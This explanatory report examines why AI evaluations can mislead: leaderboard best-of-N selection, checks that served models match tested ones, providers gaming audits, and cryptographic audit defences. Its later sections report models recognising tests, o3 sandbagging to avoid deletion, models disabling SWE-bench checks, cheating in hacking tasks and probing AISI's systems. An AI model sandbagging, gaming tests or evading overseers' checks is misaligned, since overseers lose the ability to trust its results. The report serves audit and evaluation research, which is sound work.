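Meta had also been testing many other versions on the site before the release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They collected a further 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 to count the versions under private test, and found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

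A developer could see how all its versions scored and then release whichever it liked, while the other scores stayed private. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they say this experience prompted the study.

### How much selection adds

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when every version is equally good. Suppose a developer tests N versions that all have the same true score, μ. Each measured score contains some random error because only a limited number of people vote. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s.

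The best measured score is below μ + xs only if all N scores are. The probability of this is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The average of the best score is therefore

E[best] = μ + c_N · s, where c_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

and φ is the density of the normal distribution. The factor c_N grows quickly at first and then slowly:

| Versions tested | Expected excess over the true score | Excess if s = 10 points |
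|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 22 |

If the true score is 1300 and s is 10, a developer can expect to publish 1300 by testing one version, or 1320 by testing 27 and publishing the best score. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a real lead of 20 points wins about 53% of its battles, so few users would notice the difference. But in a crowded ranking, 20 points can move a model up several places.

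The usual margin of error doesn't account for picking the best of several scores. A 95% interval around a single score would extend about 20 points either way and should miss the true value one time in twenty. Around the best of 27 scores, the same interval misses about half the time.

Real versions also differ in quality, so the version with the best score is usually better than average as well as lucky. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best measured score will then be about 28 points above the group's average, and on average half of that lead will be real. The published score will overstate the chosen version's true score by about 14 points instead of 20.

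The errors may not be independent either. If a tester puts the same fixed questions to every version, all of them share some of the error, and a developer can't exploit that shared part by picking the version with the best score.

### The dispute over the size of the advantage

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the formula above, s would have to be about 65 points for the first gain and 27 for the second, both far more than the noise in a typical Arena score.

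In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to an s of about 5. LMArena's figure is the more believable estimate of the effect from noise alone.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. This is correct, because with margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. But a developer can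 still gain from that noise by picking the best score.

LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after the release. If the winning score rests on 2,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones, an excess of 20 points falls to about 10 and continues to shrink. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that on 18 September 2025 the site began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes had arrived after release. This deals with the noise, although headlines may report the launch-day score.

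New votes do not correct for a developer choosing the version that best suits the voters. LMArena sees helping providers find their best models as a benefit of the site. That is fair if "best" means what the site's visitors prefer, but Maverick's emoticons suggest that their preferences can differ from what other users want.

The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. Singh and colleagues call it unstated and say that only some companies seem to have known about it. LMArena says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere. But in the same reply, it promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one did not.

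LMArena also stressed that it published only the score of the model that a provider released. But weeks earlier, the site had listed a version of Maverick that Meta hadn't released. Willison found the reply disappointing because a company that can submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score has an incentive to game the ranking, and the public can't see the other scores, which would show how well the company's models usually do.

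Developers can also collect the prompts that visitors send to private versions. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Any such gain comes from practice on the test's format, so re-testing the chosen model on the same kind of prompt would not remove it.

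Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score seems more valuable, because a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can at least discount it.

### The same choices in safety reports

A developer that writes its own safety report has more freedom than Meta had on LMArena, because it also runs the tests and nobody else sees the results it leaves out.

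The developer must first decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to test. Singh and colleagues note that developers commonly end up with several final candidates, each better at different tasks, so they have to choose among them. But choosing by test score makes it more likely that an unqualified model will pass. The model in the earlier example, with a true refusal rate of 94%, had a better than one-in-four chance of passing a 95% mark. If a developer has ten such candidates and tests each on a fresh sample of 300 requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 96%. Even if the developer releases the same candidate that passed, the certificate will be wrong, because that model's true refusal rate is still 94%.

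A developer can do all of this in good faith, believing that it is only picking the safest candidate. A simple remedy is to test the chosen candidate once more, on new requests, and report that score.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a test measures whether a model can complete a dangerous task, so a low score favours release. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, a developer that allows it one attempt can report a success rate of 10%. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65%. Both figures are accurate, but the second is more relevant if a malicious user can keep trying and recognise a success. The developer can lower the score further by using a poor prompt, or by withholding tools that customers will have, such as web search.

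In a refusal test, the developer can do the opposite and add protection. Meta offers Llama Guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, for other developers to build into their products. If an auditor measured Maverick's refusals with Llama Guard running, the score would be a poor guide to how a downloaded copy of Maverick behaves without it.

Readers often cannot tell which of these choices a developer made. In the Llama 4 announcement, Meta reported that "Llama 4" refuses to discuss fewer than 2% of debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. The announcement covers Scout, Maverick and a larger model still in training, but Meta does not say which of them it tested for this claim.

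A report can also go out of date without anyone noticing. After the test, a provider may fine-tune the model, rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter or compress the weights to save money. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can produce a system that nobody has tested. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator issue a deployment card for each approved model, stating the conditions under which the developer may legally deploy it. To prevent these problems, the card would need to identify the exact weights, instructions, tools and filters that the auditor tested, and list the changes that require a new test. It should also record how many versions the developer tried and how many attempts it made.

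### Checking that the served model is the tested one

Most users reach a model through an interface on someone else's servers and cannot see which weights are running. They can, however, compare its answers with answers from a known copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted reference copy and to the served model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The auditor then computes

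D = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the served answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could become by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute D each time.

The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5% and used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source. When they altered models by adding a watermark or by quantising them, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. Its power was much lower against the mildest form of quantisation. The test detected fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples more than half the time. It always detected the substitution of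 a different model, except for some close relatives within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints, each a version of a Llama model served by one of nine companies, against the weights that Meta had published. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance would explain less than one flag on average. The test flagged 11. Each check cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would alter a model's answers. (Liang co-founded one of those two, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.)

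A flag is a good reason to question a provider but weak proof of substitution, because it shows only that the answers differ, not why, or whether the difference matters. In the same study, the size of the difference was only moderately correlated with the change in accuracy on a coding test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) assesses the method less favourably. For smaller models, it found that the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, hardly better than flagging models at random. It also measured large differences between instances of the same model at a reputable provider, and concluded that differences in the software that runs a model can produce false results.

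A pass is also limited evidence, especially about safety. Gao and colleagues mostly asked models to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. If a provider removed a filter that only blocks questions about weapons, the responses to those prompts would not change. An auditor checking whether a safety result still holds should include prompts from the safety test itself.

The method also needs a trusted reference, which for an open model is the published file. For a closed model, the auditor must save the answers it receives during the evaluation and send the same prompts again after release. Arena could already do this because it holds the answers each model gave before release, and it would then not have to rely only on the developer's written confirmation.

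When the auditor has the weights, a signed identifier can show more firmly whether a model is the one that was tested. The auditor computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that is virtually certain to differ between any two different files, and signs it together with the test result. Anyone who downloads the model can then compute its hash and compare it with the signed one. But the hash also changes when a developer alters the file harmlessly, such as by converting it to another format, and it covers instructions and filters only if the auditor hashes those as well.

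For a model on the provider's own servers, a signed identifier proves much less, because the provider can attach the certified hash to every answer while running something else. A provider could supply a cryptographic proof that an answer came from particular weights, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a network roughly a thousandth the size of the larger Llama models. Some processors can instead sign a record of the software they have loaded, but the auditor must then trust the chip maker and inspect that software. Without either kind of evidence, the auditor has to keep sampling answers, which works only if the provider gives the auditor the same model as everyone else.

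## Answering auditors differently from users

A provider that runs a model on its own servers receives every query before the model does. If it can tell which queries come from an auditor, it can return passing answers to the auditor and the model's unaltered answers to everyone else. Identifying the auditor then serves the same purpose as the monitor in Volkswagen's defeat device, which detected when a car was being tested.

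Providers can often recognise an auditor easily. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. Even without notice, the queries can reveal the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send only those to the model it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes the same risk with relays, services that pass customers' queries on to a model.

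Auditors and users can also get different results when nobody intends to deceive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study of polarisation on Facebook that was criticised because the recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. Platforms change their algorithms often, so such a difference is weak evidence of intent. Internal documents can be stronger evidence, and in one case they have become public.

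### The Meta Ad Library

Meta runs the Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), described internal documents about how Meta managed those searches. In 2024 the company realised that Japanese regulators were using the library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with scam ads. It feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

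Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find scams in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads and making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, a memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta later compiled keyword lists for other countries and added the tactic to what it called a "general global playbook".

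Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, because the company removed them from its platforms too. He said fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform. He also denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation, and said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

Stone's inference from the library to the platform doesn't hold once the company uses regulators' likely search terms to decide where to look, though he is right that the deleted ads could no longer defraud anyone. Suppose that 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 removes 5% of the scam ads but all of the ones regulators would see. Reuters doesn't report how many scam ads in Japan the regulators' searches would have missed, so the actual gap is unknown.

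MLex's *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures* (2026) reports that Japanese authorities asked five social-media operators in August to strengthen their checks on advertisers' identities. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that the European Commission made a preliminary finding on 3 December that Meta's handling of scam ads breaches EU law, which Meta "firmly" rejected. The reported findings don't mention the library searches.

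### How few answers a provider needs to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite the Ad Library case in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* and calculate how cheap this kind of gaming can be. They study a model that answers yes or no, such as one that approves or rejects loans, and an auditor who checks whether it treats two groups equally. The auditor measures the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' rates of positive answers:

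d = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0)

If the model approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The auditor sends the model a list of queries, called the audit set, and calculates the gap from the answers. The model passes if the gap, in either direction, is at most a tolerance, ε.

A provider whose gap is too large can change some of the answers before returning them. In a group of 200, changing one answer shifts that group's approval rate by 1/200. Changes in the smaller group shift the gap fastest, so the number of changed answers, m, must be at least

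m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min

where n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. In the paper's example, the audit set has 400 queries, half about each group, and the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The provider needs to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. If the smaller group accounted for only 40 of the 400 queries, one changed answer would be enough.

With 400 queries, chance alone can shift the measured gap by several percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss an excess of one point even if the provider were honest. But larger excesses are also easy to hide. A provider can hide ten points by changing 20 answers, or 5% of the total.

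The auditor's main protection is to include some check queries (the paper calls them canaries) to which it already knows the honest answer. If the provider changes the answer to any of these, the auditor catches it. The chance of this is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

Here n is the number of queries in the audit set, m is the number of answers the provider changes, and k is the number of check queries. The factor q is the probability that the provider cannot tell a check query from the rest. If q is 0, the provider recognises all the check queries and does not change the answers to them.

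If check queries are perfectly disguised (q = 1) and the provider changes two of 400 answers, the chance of detection with 20 check queries is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. For a 50% chance, the auditor would need about 140 check queries, more than a third of the audit set. If the provider changes 20 answers to hide a ten-point excess, the chance of detection with 20 check queries is 64%.

To use the formula, the auditor needs to know the honest answer, meaning the one the model normally gives. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting it from crowd workers or from the provider's public interface. However, crowd workers supply the correct answer, which may differ from the model's. In the paper's tests on credit-card data, the model was right about 82% of the time. An honest provider would therefore disagree with about four out of 20 correct labels, so the auditor could not treat one mismatch as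 proof of cheating. Asking through the public interface avoids this problem, as long as the provider doesn't recognise the auditor there as well.

### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues propose a defence in which the provider answers a long list of questions without learning which answers the auditor reads. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from someone else's database without revealing which entry. The audit works as follows:

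1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set of N queries, larger than the set the auditor needs.
2. The provider runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which stops it from changing the answers later.
3. The auditor picks its n audit queries from the candidates at random and keeps the choice secret.
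4. To read an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider cannot tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted 0s.
5. The provider multiplies its table by the encrypted list and returns the result, which is still encrypted.
6. The auditor decrypts the result and checks it against the digest. After reading all n answers, it calculates the gap and compares the answers to its check queries with the ones it expected.

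Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor's list is 0, 0, 1, 0, and the provider computes (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 1. The encryption scheme lets the provider compute this sum without decrypting anything. Every answer goes into the calculation, so the provider cannot tell which one the auditor wanted.

A provider that wants to cheat must now reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample may be larger than the gap in the full set. The paper's main theorem gives a number of changed answers that is enough for the provider to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

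m = (d_C − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here d_C is the gap across the candidate set, N_min is the size of the smaller group in that set, and n_min is its size in the secret audit set. The square root is the safety margin.

Godinot and colleagues say the theorem shows that the provider must make this many changes, but the proof shows only that this many would be enough. The proof uses a worst-case inequality, so a provider could usually manage with fewer. For example, suppose the tolerance is a generous 25 points, the gap is 26 points and the candidate set has 2,000 queries, half about each group. The auditor secretly reads 400 answers, including answers to 20 perfectly disguised check queries. The third row of the table replaces the theorem's margin with a standard approximation of sampling error, which gives about 7 points instead of 21.

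| What the provider does | Chance of meeting the tolerance | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 audit queries and changes two answers | Certain | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Faces a hidden set and follows the theorem | At least 95% | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 90% |
| Faces a hidden set and uses the smaller margin | About 95% | About 80 of 2,000 | 4% | 56% |
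| Faces a hidden set and only just reaches the tolerance | About 50% | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

Hiding the audit set therefore helps a good deal, though less than the theorem suggests. A provider that knows the audit queries can guarantee that it meets the tolerance by changing two answers. If it doesn't know them, changing the same share of answers leaves the result to chance, and near-certainty requires many more changes. Detection depends on the share of answers changed, so a larger candidate set does not by itself make detection more likely. A provider that wants a safety margin has to change a larger share, which makes it easier to catch, but one willing to accept an even chance of passing is no easier to catch than before.

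The paper's experiments use three datasets: records of credit-card defaults, US criminal records from a study of reoffending, and social-media posts labelled for hate speech. The researchers trained models on these and measured gaps by attributes such as gender, race and language, giving seven settings. In each, they assumed the provider wanted to hide half its gap and have an 80% chance of passing, then used the formulas to calculate the changes needed and the chance of detection.

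Detection was most likely for race in the criminal records, where the gap was 16 points. The number of changed answers rose from 39 with a known audit set to 156 with a hidden one. There, 50 check queries raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. For gender in the credit-card data, detection rose from 20% to 36%. Detection stayed below 3% for the hate-speech data, where the gap was under one point and the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates.

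Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection in most settings when there were few check queries, but this follows largely from the choice of tolerance. In all seven settings, the theorem's safety margin is larger than the tolerance, so the provider could not meet the theorem's condition even with no gap. The calculation then assumes that the provider removes the entire gap. When the audit set is known, the provider removes only half of it, because the tolerance is half the gap. The provider therefore changes about twice the share of answers when the set is hidden, whatever the dataset.

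The cryptography adds little overhead. Retrieving one entry from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers if packed tightly, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of data. With an 8 GiB table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. These figures exclude the initial set-up and the computation needed to run the model on every candidate, which is trivial for a small classifier but could become the largest part of the work for a large language model.

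### What hiding the queries leaves open

The provider still knows that every query in the candidate set belongs to an audit, even though it doesn't know which answers the auditor will read. It could therefore answer the whole set with a fairer model than the one its customers use. The digest would not reveal this, because it shows only that the answers stayed the same after the provider committed to them. Check queries could reveal it if the auditor knows what the provider tells customers. Godinot and colleagues also warn that a pass is weak evidence of behaviour outside the candidate set if that set doesn't represent what users ask.

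The paper's guarantees cover binary classifiers. It extends them to a second fairness measure, the gap in true-positive rates, and says they should also apply to models that choose among several categories. Some tests of language models could fit this framework too. A refusal test reduces each answer to "refused" or "helped", so a provider with a true refusal rate of 90% on 400 requests would have to change 20 answers to reach a 95% pass mark. Private information retrieval can deliver text as well as single digits.

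Check queries are harder to adapt to free text. A language model may word its answer differently each time, or refuse a request once and help the next time, so a single mismatch isn't proof of cheating. The auditor would have to ask each check question repeatedly and compare the two sets of answers statistically, as Gao and colleagues did with commercial Llama endpoints. Even then, *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider for swapping models just because it gives the model different standing instructions.

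*AgentProv* covers agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a code runner. It compares how often the model picks each tool in set situations. Each pick is a choice from a short list, so it is closer to a classifier's output. The method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. But identifying the model is a smaller task than showing that an agent behaves safely over a long job. In a test of long-job safety, the auditor's next input depends on what the agent has just done, so the two sides cannot list every query in advance.

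An auditor would not need a list if the provider ran the model directly on encrypted queries. Godinot and colleagues consider this design stronger but still impractical, because it takes far more computation and often requires changing the model.

### Testing through ordinary accounts

The simplest way for auditors to avoid recognition is to pose as customers. The West Virginia researchers did something similar when they measured diesel cars' emissions on Californian roads instead of in a laboratory. Posing as a customer requires nothing from the provider, and it tests the service that people receive, including any filters and instructions around the model.

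*IMMACULATE* (2026) combines this approach with cryptography. Its auditor submits random queries as a normal user, then checks whether the provider computed the answers with the model it claims to run. The design assumes that a cheating provider cheats on at least 10% of queries. At that rate, 29 random queries have a 95% chance of including at least one dishonest answer. If the provider cheated on only 0.5% of queries, the auditor would need about 600 queries for the same chance.

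Anonymous testing works better for some properties than others. Loan applications or everyday questions blend in with ordinary traffic, but several hundred requests for help with poisons from one new account stand out. Anonymous testing also can't begin until customers can use the model, which is too late for a certifier deciding whether to allow a release.

Ordinary accounts and hidden audit sets would work well together, since ordinary accounts supply the honest answers that hidden audit sets need for their check queries. The auditor should collect those answers before proposing the candidate set, because afterwards the provider could compare incoming queries with that set and recognise the ones that matter.

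### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor can also check whether the answers are plausible by comparing them with a set of cases whose correct answers it knows. A provider that changes too many answers will then look surprisingly inaccurate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this defence fails if the provider knows what the auditor considers plausible, because the provider can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. The auditor must therefore keep its labelled cases private, since a public dataset gives no protection against a determined provider.

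A provider can cheat even when the labels are private, because honest models make mistakes and the provider can hide its changes among them. In the researchers' experiments, honest models disagreed with the labels on roughly 10 to 20% of cases, and a provider could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero as the researchers increased the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000. Models do this task well, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other three settings, including predictions of whether someone had a job, a provider could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor used.

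The researchers also note that the best way to fake fairness is to apply the standard methods for repairing an unfair model only to the audit set. A provider that could do this would already have the tools to make its service fairer, although using them might reduce accuracy or profit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

An auditor could require evidence of what the provider ran instead of looking for signs of cheating. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data such as the model's weights. Godinot and colleagues describe existing systems that prove that a developer trained a decision tree fairly, or that a deployed model's outputs were fair on the data it received. These guarantees are stronger than those of a hidden audit set, but the provider has to cooperate actively, and producing the proofs can take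 a lot of computation.

Proofs sent only to the auditor show that the auditor got the approved model, but not that anyone else did. Proofs about data received in use come closer to what a certifier wants, because they cover the provider's real traffic.

Processors that sign a record of the software they have loaded offer a cheaper kind of evidence. If customers' apps check that signature, the provider cannot secretly send them to a different model. The signed record must cover any filters and routing rules, since those could treat some users differently. This approach requires trusting the chip maker, and Godinot and colleagues note that the provider must also have suitable machines.

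Proofs and hardware can show that everyone gets the same weights, but those weights may still respond differently to an auditor's queries than to a user's. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) both prove that black-box tests cannot rule out every hidden conditional behaviour.

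## Models that recognise or cheat tests without being told to

A model can behave differently in a test even if nobody designed it to. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or a second model) scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that behaves well only when a task looks graded receives the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere, so training does not discourage this behaviour. The developer may never find out, and a certifier who sees only test results cannot tell such a model from a safe one or from one with a built-in defeat device.

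How far the score misleads depends on how well the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Let r_test be the share of test items that the model treats as a test, and r_use the share of ordinary requests that it mistakes for one. Let a be its rate of good behaviour when it treats an input as a test, and b its rate otherwise. If test items and ordinary requests are alike in other ways, the test overstates good behaviour by

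gap = (r_test − r_use) × (a − b)

Suppose a model treats 80% of test items and 10% of ordinary requests as tests. It behaves well 99% of the time when it treats a request as a test and 70% of the time otherwise. It will then score 93% on the test and 73% in use. If it behaved equally well either way, there would be no gap, however good it was at spotting tests. Most published figures on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, cover only how often models treat test items and ordinary requests as tests.

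### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

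More recent models do somewhat better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to 12 models about 746 newer transcripts and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The study also found a flaw in this kind of measurement, which is that ratings depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. Whichever model was judging, it rated real conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any provider's traffic.

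Asking a model directly gives a rough upper limit on its ability to notice tests, because a model that cannot pick out test transcripts when asked is unlikely to notice a test unprompted. Li and colleagues point out that this assumes the model answers honestly.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions the test of its own accord, which can give a very different result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who tracked only the remarks would have concluded that the problem was going away. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found remarks about alignment testing in 16% of its samples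 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop, too, may not mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look inside the network for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) did this for six open models using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. An AUROC of 0.7 is only moderate separation, and the probe may partly have picked up differences in subject and style between the two sets of prompts. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and answers to the prompts that the probe rated most test-like were hardly more likely to show any.

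OpenAI researchers have read models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen, rather than about the task itself. OpenAI's version of the post reports that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

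Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested Chinese models on a version of Anthropic's fictional misalignment scenarios, but news reports disagree about what the scores mean. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest at nearly 80%. It describes the score as the share of cases in which a model both recognised the test and adjusted its answer. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, says the research measured recognition only. Chow's narrower reading seems safer, because running a model only on test scenarios cannot show how it would have behaved outside them.

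### Recognising a test and acting on it

There is less evidence that models hide bad behaviour when they recognise a test. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for this behaviour in 13 open-weight models using honeypots, which are tests that give a model a chance to misbehave. No model reliably hid bad behaviour. Some declined to misbehave out of honesty, and others misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test.

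A test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that recognises the test may misbehave in it, which makes a − b negative. For example, the model may treat a simulated crime as harmless because nobody gets hurt. Developers sometimes offer this explanation for bad results, and it can be true, but they should have to show it with a test that the model doesn't recognise.

Other experiments do find changes that favour the model. In a 2025 collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research that O'Brien describes, o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. It sandbagged without being told to, but the researchers had supplied the motive, so the result doesn't show how often a model would underperform in an ordinary test.

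Anthropic has measured the effect more directly, by weakening the internal signal that distinguishes a test from a normal conversation and then rerunning its tests. According to the system-card passage that Ivanov quotes on the forum LessWrong, this moderately increased misbehaviour. The new rate was above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weakening random signals had a much smaller effect, which makes it less likely that misbehaviour rose only because the intervention disrupted the model.

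### Cheating inside capability tests

An agent can also spoil a capability test by getting the answer without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman report that, besides looking up solutions to Cybench challenges, models cheated by exploiting gaps in how tests were scored. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, some models disabled the checks that their code had to pass. In the US centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, a model is supposed to exploit a particular security flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the records, a model succeeded by crashing the server instead.

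AISI studied attempts as well as successes. In July 2026 it published AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers tasks where a model must hack into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. A second model read the records and marked any action that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model:

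| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models, but not the difference in rates between the top and bottom of the table. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. It treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

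Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result.

Attempts to cheat can extend to systems outside the test. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models with reduced safety limits broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a hacking assessment.

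*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, reports much higher rates. The researchers gave 22 models web-search tools and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges, and ran each challenge under three sets of instructions. They checked every record with a judge model and a pattern-matching program, and people settled the remaining disagreements. They excluded one model's results under the second set of instructions because it had barely attempted the tasks.

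| Instructions about cheating | Tasks with an attempt to cheat | Passes | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 132 |
| A rule against it | 18.6% | 204 | 174 |
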